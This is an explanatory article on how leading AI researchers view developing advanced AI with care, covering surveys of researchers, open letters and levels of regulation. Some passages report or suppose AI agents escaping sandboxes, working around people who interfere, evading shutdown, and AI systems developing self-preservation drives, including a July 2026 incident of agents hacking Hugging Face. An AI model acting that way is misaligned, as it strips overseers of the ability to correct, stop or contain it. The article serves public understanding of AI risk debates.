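# Should advanced AI be developed with care? Where leading AI researchers agree and where they differ

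## Who the researchers are and what "care" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the branch of research and policy that tries to prevent harm from AI. It grew from a specialist concern into a public dispute after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Some of the scientists whose work made such programs possible now warn that later versions could escape human control. Other equally prominent scientists consider that fear baseless. Both sides still say developers should take care, a phrase that can mean anything from a well-built test environment to a legal ban.

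### How the systems work

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first run text through it and have it assign a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. If it gave the actual next word a probability p, its error on that word is −ln p, which is close to zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Researchers call the average error cross-entropy. Raising e to that average gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word. For example, a model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

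A second stage turns the text predictor into a product. People rate answers, and developers adjust the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. Developers also set tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass tests, and reinforce whatever led to success. Nobody writes complete rules for the finished model's behaviour. Developers choose what to reward, then have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

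Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include being harmless. The narrower meaning distinguishes alignment from misuse, since a criminal can still use a perfectly obedient system.

An AI agent is a model that other software has connected to tools. The software gives the model a goal, and the model outputs an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. During tests, developers usually confine agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with little or no access to the outside world.

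Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Neither term has an agreed test. Authors differ over how much "nearly all" leaves out and who counts as a capable human, so two forecasts of AGI may refer to different events.

As of December 2026, the strongest systems match leading specialists at some expert work but remain uneven elsewhere. Within ten days in November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released three Gemini 4 models and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.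 The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which computers check proofs step by step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026); the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the result. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared the new models on 206 tasks from eleven specialist fields. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

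### The researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered networks that is the basis of all these systems. Forlini (2026) writes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks. Hinton is professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He sold a small company to Google in 2013 and worked there until 2023, when he left to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI and whose first donors already funded work on AI risk.

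LeCun left Meta, the owner of Facebook, at the end of 2025 after twelve years there (Paul and Rooprai, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion*), though some news pages still give his old title. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The company is developing what he calls world models. Fortune (2025) describes these as systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan actions instead of only predicting the next word. AMI's prospects therefore depend partly on whether he is right that language models will fall short.

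Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward. Barto is professor emeritus at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, a post with no commercial stake in AI. Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta and in 2023 joined Keen Technologies, a start-up that aims to build AGI. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and founded a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, where he works, to research how to keep AI under human control. The centre depends on grants for this research.

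Andrew Ng co-founded Google's deep-learning team and the online-course company Coursera. He runs AI Fund, which starts and finances companies that build on AI, so new rules on models could raise those companies' costs. He joined Amazon's board in 2024. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016 and now writes books and a newsletter critical of language models. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who did his doctoral research with him, wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, about AI products that do not work as advertised. Their visible commercial interest is in their writing.

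The remaining four work for companies that build frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist of OpenAI, which pays its staff partly in equity and may list its shares as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and runs it as Google DeepMind. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AI that predicts protein shapes. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it, and agreed to buy another $10 billion of its shares alongside the November flotation, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

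Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI researcher, co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and is its chief executive. Jack Clark, another co-founder, used to head its policy work and now leads its in-house Anthropic Institute. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each sold about 3.4 million shares in the flotation and kept nearly 240 million. At the $83 offer price, each remaining stake was worth almost $20 billion. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that all seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. That would leave Amodei and Clark with about $4 billion each at the offer price.

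These interests do not divide researchers neatly, and arguments about motive can point in opposite directions. LeCun told Forlini that warnings of extinction from Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that in November he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would outlaw freely available models and leave him in control. The first claim implies that the warnings lose Anthropic business, and the second that they help protect it from competitors. Both could be true if Amodei expected to gain more from regulation than he lost in sales, but LeCun gives no evidence for the motive in his post. LeCun himself gains if investors lose faith in language models, so both men's financial interests are a reason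 to check their claims more closely.

### Four dangers

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. In November 2026 the College Board, which runs US university entrance tests, confirmed that hackers had broken into one of its systems. Early findings pointed to an open-source AI tool called ARTEX, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a round-up of the month's AI news.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. It can happen without a malicious human. If training rewards behaviour that differs from what developers wanted, a capable agent may keep producing the rewarded behaviour and work around anyone who interferes. Researchers can disagree about whether a real incident shows loss of control beginning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun judged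 that the agents had done what people asked of them inside badly designed sandboxes, which would make the incident an ordinary failure of computer security.

Concentration of power means that a few people gain more influence through AI than courts, voters or competitors can check. Anthropic's share structure illustrates the concern. According to Financial Express, one special share lets a trust appoint a majority of the board, and another gives a company controlled by the founders 50.1% of the total vote. This could protect a costly safety policy from impatient shareholders, but it also prevents outside shareholders from outvoting the founders on most questions.

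Everyday social harm comes from products that work as designed. A French expert committee told President Macron in November that generative AI, which produces text and images, could damage people's thinking, their mental health and the way society works. Xinhua reports that the committee recommended limits on flattery by chatbots, among other measures.

Reducing one danger from AI can increase another. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Amodei is concerned about misuse, and told a United States Senate subcommittee in 2023 that once a powerful model is released this way, its maker can no longer monitor its use or withdraw access. LeCun replies that restricting the weights would concentrate power, because the few companies allowed to hold them would decide what everyone else can do and learn. According to NDTV, Amodei said in July 2026 that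 Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. That narrows the disagreement to who should decide which capabilities are dangerous, and on what evidence.

### Five levels of care

Proposals for care differ mainly in how much they would make developers do, or give up.

| Level | What it demands | A concrete measure |
|---|---|---|
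| 1 | Ordinary engineering and product safety | Seal the sandbox before running an agent in it |
| 2 | Disclosure and outside testing | Give independent evaluators access inside the laboratory |
| 3 | Binding conditions before training or release | Forbid sale until the product passes a risk assessment |
| 4 | A deliberately slower pace | Agree across companies on longer gaps between large training runs |
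| 5 | Prohibition until stated conditions are met | Outlaw superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe |

Almost anyone can endorse care in general. LeCun, who has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, thinks better design can prevent them, which is level 1. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, quotes him as calling his own company's approach "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models. Anthropic goes further. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside its offices whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That places it at level 2 unconditionally and at level 4 conditionally. The difference makes commercial sense, because a competent firm would pay for secure sandboxes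 anyway, whereas a firm that slows down alone loses sales to its rivals.

Official language can be just as hard to place. At a summit in Barbados in November, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by credible and independent oversight. That could mean anything from level 2 to level 5, depending on what the overseers could order. The French committee was more specific and asked for risk assessment before products reach the market. This is level 3 only if a bad result blocks the sale, and level 2 if the company just has to publish the assessment.

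Pachocki's recent proposal raises the same difficulty. According to Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, he published OpenAI's internal training curves and asked AI companies to adopt cross-entropy or perplexity as a common measure for pacing safety. Companies could use this measure for disclosure by publishing the number, or for level 4 by agreeing to stop and wait when a model reached a certain value. To make their positions on care comparable, researchers therefore need to specify the level, the systems it covers, who enforces it and what would trigger it.

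### Three kinds of agreement

The weakest kind of agreement is accepting the same words. LeCun and Amodei could both sign a statement that AI should be safe and controllable. A lawmaker would learn little from their signatures, because LeCun could mean building a different kind of system, while Amodei could mean testing the present kind more strictly.

People can support the same measure for unrelated reasons and with different views of the future. Someone who fears losing control of AI may want compulsory testing before release because it could catch an agent that evades shutdown. A critic of chatbots may want the same rule because it could catch a product that encourages delusions.

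Agreement on a probability is rarer and harder to establish. Two people agree only if they give about the same number for the same event by the same date. Many researchers state a "P(doom)", their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, but definitions and time limits vary, so two researchers who give the same figure may be estimating different things.

A simple comparison of expected gains and losses connects the last two kinds. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would bring, r the fraction of the risk that a measure removes and c the measure's cost. By this comparison, the measure is worth taking when p × r × L is greater than c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disaster would bring a loss of 1,000 units and the measure would halve its probability. A person who puts p at 10% expects the measure to save 50 units, and a person who puts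 it at 0.1% expects it to save half a unit. If outside testing has this effect and costs 0.2 units, both should support it, although their estimates differ a hundredfold. If a slowdown has the same effect but costs 10 units, only the first person should support it. So the fact that two people both support testing is weak evidence that both would support a slowdown.

People who agree on p can still want opposite policies. Two researchers who both put p at 10% will disagree about a slowdown if one expects engineers to use the time to fix faults and the other expects a less careful rival to take the lead, which would make r negative. An alliance based only on support for the same measure is also liable to break up once one party gets what it wanted. If testing stops chatbots from flattering users but agents still escape their sandboxes, a researcher who joined because of the flattery has no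 further reason to stay in the alliance.

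## What surveys of AI researchers found

Most AI researchers never sign open letters or argue about AI in public, so surveys are the main evidence of what they think. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of these surveys and has questioned researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In its latest survey, nearly three quarters of respondents wanted more research on safety, and about half put the probability of a catastrophe at 10% or more. Respondents split almost evenly over whether development should speed up or slow down.

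### Extinction, safety research and pace

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest wave, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 answers, a 10% response rate, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The earlier waves had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

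In the question that newspapers quote most often, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of control over humanity's future. This version of the question sets no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard that adapted the question, reports that the median answer among 1,321 researchers in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents give very high figures. The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion, since people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and a modest shift can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

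A quarter of the December 2024 respondents answered 1% or less, and another quarter answered 25% or more. About three quarters therefore put the probability at 1% or higher, which is enough to justify an easy precaution, if not a burdensome one. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, goes too far in concluding from this spread that the field cannot agree on anything.

AI Impacts also varied the wording of its questions. According to its *FAQ* on methods, the 2023 respondents answered four different questions about outcomes like extinction. The median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the one that asked about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so a disaster caused that way cannot be more likely than one caused by AI in any way. Different people answered the two versions,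 so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely. The difference is small compared with the spread between individuals. When AI Impacts pooled three versions from December 2024, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Portfolio mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, without suggesting answers, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the extinction estimates, since a person can put extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about something nearer. The December 2024 respondents also rated a list of scenarios for the next thirty years. Of these respondents, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between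 69% and 72% were as concerned about dangerous groups gaining tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian control over populations, and about growing inequality. Fewer, 46%, had this level of concern about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Researchers agree far more about safety research. In 2016, 47% wanted the field to give it higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, put the share at 68%. AI Impacts found 70% in 2023 and 72% in December 2024. All these respondents compared what they wanted with the amount of safety work at the time. That amount probably grew between surveys, so a steady share of about 70% would mean that researchers came to want more safety work than before. The term "safety" was also broad. In the 2021 survey, it covered making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better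 at following their operators' intentions, which even researchers who don't fear extinction could want.

AI Impacts asked which global speed of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, and no answer won a majority. In December 2024, 34% chose a speed faster than the current one, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose a slower one. The share who chose a much slower speed rose from 5% to 9%.

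### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts asks about the arrival of very capable AI in two ways. Some questions concern "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others concern the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could take over every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that beat people at every task could also do every job. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and Portfolio's report show that respondents put it decades later.

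| Survey wave | Machines better at every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation automatable: 50% chance by | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap appeared in the first survey, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents expected an even chance of machines beating people at every task within 45 years, but it gives a median of 100 years for the full automation of labour.

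In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected AI that could do everything better than people to go unused for several generations. Perhaps some did, because they were thinking of laws, customs and slow employers, although the question was about what machines could do. Others may have pictured a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation" and something much narrower when they read "task". Grace and colleagues have not settled on an explanation. This seriously affects public debate, because a politician who quotes 2042 and one who quotes 2098 can cite the same survey, and only the first date falls within most current careers.

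The trend toward earlier dates is more reliable than either date, since AI Impacts kept its questions almost identical and both dates moved closer in every wave after 2022. Some of the thirteen-year shift between 2022 and 2023 may come from a change in who took part, because AI Impacts went from drawing participants from two conferences to drawing them from six publication venues. ChatGPT was also released between those waves. The 2024 wave used six venues again, and the first date still moved five years closer.

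The forecast date moved earlier in each successive survey, from 2061 to 2060, 2047 and then 2042, which is a reason to doubt the respondents' skill as forecasters. Forecasters who use all the information they have should be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier, because if they expect to move it earlier next year, they should move it now. Four surveys of different people cannot prove a bias, but they suggest that researchers were slow to absorb the progress they saw. Writing about AI is a different skill from publishing predictions that can be scored, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate panel of experts to test how well they predict. Grace and colleagues cautioned against taking expert predictions as a reliable guide to the truth, as Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports.

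### Tools or agents

While AI Impacts measures how worried researchers are, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs that make them worried or calm. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 contacts from LinkedIn, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a much higher bar than matching a capable person.

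Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases eight of them and gives each professional group's average rating.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
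| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools with no goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always switch off a misbehaving AI | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

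The 77% in the first row is less impressive next to the fourth row. If 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 42% agreed that AGI is too distant to worry about, at least 19% must have agreed with both, because the two shares add up to 119%. By the same arithmetic, at least 20% thought both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks. These answers can be consistent, since a respondent might think that catastrophic risk deserves some specialists' attention and that most public talk about it is exaggerated. But they show that people with very different levels of alarm can easily agree with the same statement.

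Field also found that people who thought AIs would remain tools tended to think that an off switch would always work and that others overstated the risks. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the opposite view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", support precaution and expect advanced systems to try to preserve themselves. The split matched respondents' preferences about building AGI. Those who favoured building it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it.

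This account of the disagreement is plausible, and it fits the dispute over whether agents that break out of a test environment have escaped control or simply exploited bad engineering. But the evidence shows that certain beliefs tend to go together, not that researchers fall into two separate camps. Field linked two answers when their correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, was at least 0.25. At that threshold, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (the square of 0.25). The average rating for the statement that AIs will be tools was 3.06, almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so many respondents probably hold a mixture of both views.

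The group averages warrant even more caution. They are all multiples of one seventh for safety researchers and one fourteenth for industry professionals, which suggests that only about seven and fourteen people in those groups rated the statements. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else on the off switch is still large enough to take seriously, but the difference between academics and industry is too small.

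The paper also has some internal discrepancies. The abstract gives 78% for the statement about catastrophic risks, while the results table and the discussion give 77%, probably because of rounding. A more important discrepancy concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

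### Does knowledge produce concern?

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety research, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. For example, 15% of respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents. If Field is right, better teaching would persuade many sceptics.

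Worry about AI could also lead people to read about it. Safety researchers learn the vocabulary as part of their job, and some presumably chose the job because they were worried. Interest and concern can go together strongly, as they did in the Harvard study. The audience was already very worried before hearing the speakers, and put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 50.5% on average. That was about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023, though the audience was not made up of AI researchers and the organisers had changed the question slightly.

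The link Field found is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Only 23% of respondents, or about 26 people at most, knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% of them who trusted the off switch were about four people.

People can agree with an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed with one of its main predictions, that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation. The most concerned respondents were in turn slightly less familiar with engineering concepts, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that concern comes from not knowing enough about how the systems work.

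The best test in the study was an experiment in which Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts and then rate the statements again. The texts were Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI in the near future, an older essay by Bill Joy mainly about the dangers of other technologies, and, for comparison, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. Their concern rose slightly after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and people reacted similarly to very different texts.

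This result does not clearly support Field's explanation, but it does not refute it either, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and reading an excerpt for five minutes is a poor substitute for knowing a field. Researchers would need to follow a larger group for months, before and after a proper course, to find out how much of the concern comes from learning.

### Surveys of AGI and the mood in 2026

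Field's respondents doubted that existing methods could produce AGI, and so did those in a larger survey. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an international scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for the 2025 report of its presidential panel on the future of AI research. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About 70% opposed halting AGI research until there were mechanisms to assure full safety and control. Doubts about current methods may partly explain this opposition, since researchers who don't expect those methods to come near AGI have less reason to want a halt.

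By October 2026, AI systems were far stronger. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers online between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Yet 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% considered current methods sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. These answers look more favourable to current methods than Field's 27%, but Cybernews used a less demanding definition of AGI and offered a "might be" option, so the difference does not show that anyone changed their mind.

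Of the respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible and 7.8% rejected it outright. More than four in ten put the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll. Even so, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power and economic upheaval, and a smaller share chose AI pursuing the wrong goals.

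Nearly 40% of the 103 respondents wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and a quarter wanted to keep the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, which matches the sum of the first two groups. Even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%, and the poll cannot establish that a majority of researchers hold this view. The poll also came soon after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly of human extinction, and some of the concern may be temporary.

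Views on AI that improves itself may have changed more. In 2016 AI Impacts asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. 29% of respondents thought the argument more likely right than wrong, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely to be right. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The two results are only loosely comparable, because 25 interviewees cannot represent the field and a person can call a risk severe without thinking it probable.

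### Who did not answer

About nine in ten of the people invited to the latest AI Impacts survey did not reply, and their views are unknown. If people who hold a certain view are k times as likely to respond as everyone else, and a share s of respondents holds that view, then the share among all those invited is s / (s + k(1 − s)). In the survey, 72% of respondents supported more safety research. If supporters were twice as likely to reply, the share among all those invited would be 56%, and it would fall below half only if they were more than about 2.6 times as likely. For Field's 77%, that ratio would be about 3.3. The finding that 51% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or higher is much more sensitive to nonresponse, since a ratio of 1.05 would bring it below half and a ratio of 2 would reduce it to 34%.

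Nobody has measured k directly. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for participation bias and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but this comparison can't show what the people who didn't reply think. AI Impacts also paid participants, which should attract some who have no interest in the subject. One critic in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, calculated that these payments came to about $138,000 and proposed inviting only 4,000 people and offering each $100. The same money would then pay for 1,380 answers, a response rate of about 35%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano responded by asking how large the critic thought the bias might be. The size matters because a bias that could overturn the 51% might not overturn the 72%.

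The bias could also make researchers look too hopeful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Companies that build frontier models now publish less at academic conferences, so AI Impacts probably reached too few of their employees. Those employees see unreleased systems and have a financial interest in them, so it is hard to guess which way their absence shifts the results.

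The newest AI Impacts answers were already 21 months old when they were published, and the respondents had not seen the models or incidents of 2025 and 2026. Their views on safety research changed little between 2023 and 2024, so the figure on that question is probably still roughly right. Their forecast dates and their views on the pace of AI development are more likely to have changed.

### How much care the majority wants

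More safety research is the only measure here with a large majority that would probably remain if everyone surveyed had responded. Companies can hire safety researchers, and governments can fund them, without delaying any product, so this support fits level 1 on the scale of care (ordinary engineering and product safety). These answers don't show whether the same majority would back compulsory outside testing (level 2) or conditions that could block a release (level 3).

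About a third of researchers supported a deliberately slower pace (level 4) in December 2024. The October 2026 poll suggests that this share has grown, though the questions differed. Cybernews asked what should happen to the most powerful models, while AI Impacts asked which global speed would make people most optimistic. The closest evidence on level 5, prohibition until stated conditions are met, is the AAAI question on halting AGI research, to which most respondents answered no.

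Researchers who think the danger is high do not always support slowing down. In December 2024, 51% of respondents put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, but only 34% preferred a slower pace. Even if everyone who preferred a slower pace was in the more worried half, about a third of that half would have preferred the current pace or a faster one, or stated no preference.

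## What researchers signed, and what they declined to sign

Open letters are signed, unlike the anonymous surveys of thousands of researchers, so readers can see which demands a particular researcher endorsed and which they did not. Five texts from March 2023 to October 2026 range from a general statement of concern to a call for a ban. Bengio and Russell signed all four that were open to them, and LeCun signed none. The heads of the largest laboratories signed only texts that left their companies free to continue their work.

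### A pause, then a single sentence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. Such a pause is level 4 on the scale of care, a deliberately slower pace. Bengio, Russell and Marcus signed. According to Courthouse News, so did more than 1,000 other researchers and technologists, including Elon Musk.

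LeCun said he disagreed with the letter's premise, and he thought the danger was too small to justify a pause. In a joint broadcast that April, he and Ng argued that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Hinton did not sign either, though he was as worried as many of the signatories, so a missing signature doesn't show that a researcher thought the danger was small. He thought a pause would do little to reduce the danger because people in China would keep working on AI if Americans stopped.

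On 30 May 2023, about ten weeks after the pause letter, Hinton did sign the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Bengio, Russell and Barto signed too, along with Chinese scientists such as Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng. So did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who headed the three laboratories then widely seen as the most advanced and had not signed the pause letter.

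The sentence names no specific measure, so it can't be placed on the scale of care. A government could satisfy it with a research grant or a ban. LeCun still declined to sign, arguing that superhuman AI did not exist and was nowhere near the top of the list of threats to humanity. A year later he wrote that people needed a hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat" before urgently working out how to control superhuman AI, according to The Independent's *The world still needs to urgently address the danger of AI*.

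### From red lines to a ban

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and DeepMind's Ian Goodfellow signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The signatories had not even specified what the lines should be. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, pointed out that this call, unlike the texts that Altman, Amodei and Musk had supported in 2023, asked for binding rules.

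A month later the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". According to CyberScoop, the ban was to stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This is level 5, prohibition until stated conditions are met. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. That autumn a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories.

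Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun did not sign. LeCun had recently called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building it, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. LeCun considers today's language models a technical dead end, so he has little reason to support a ban aimed at the companies that build them.

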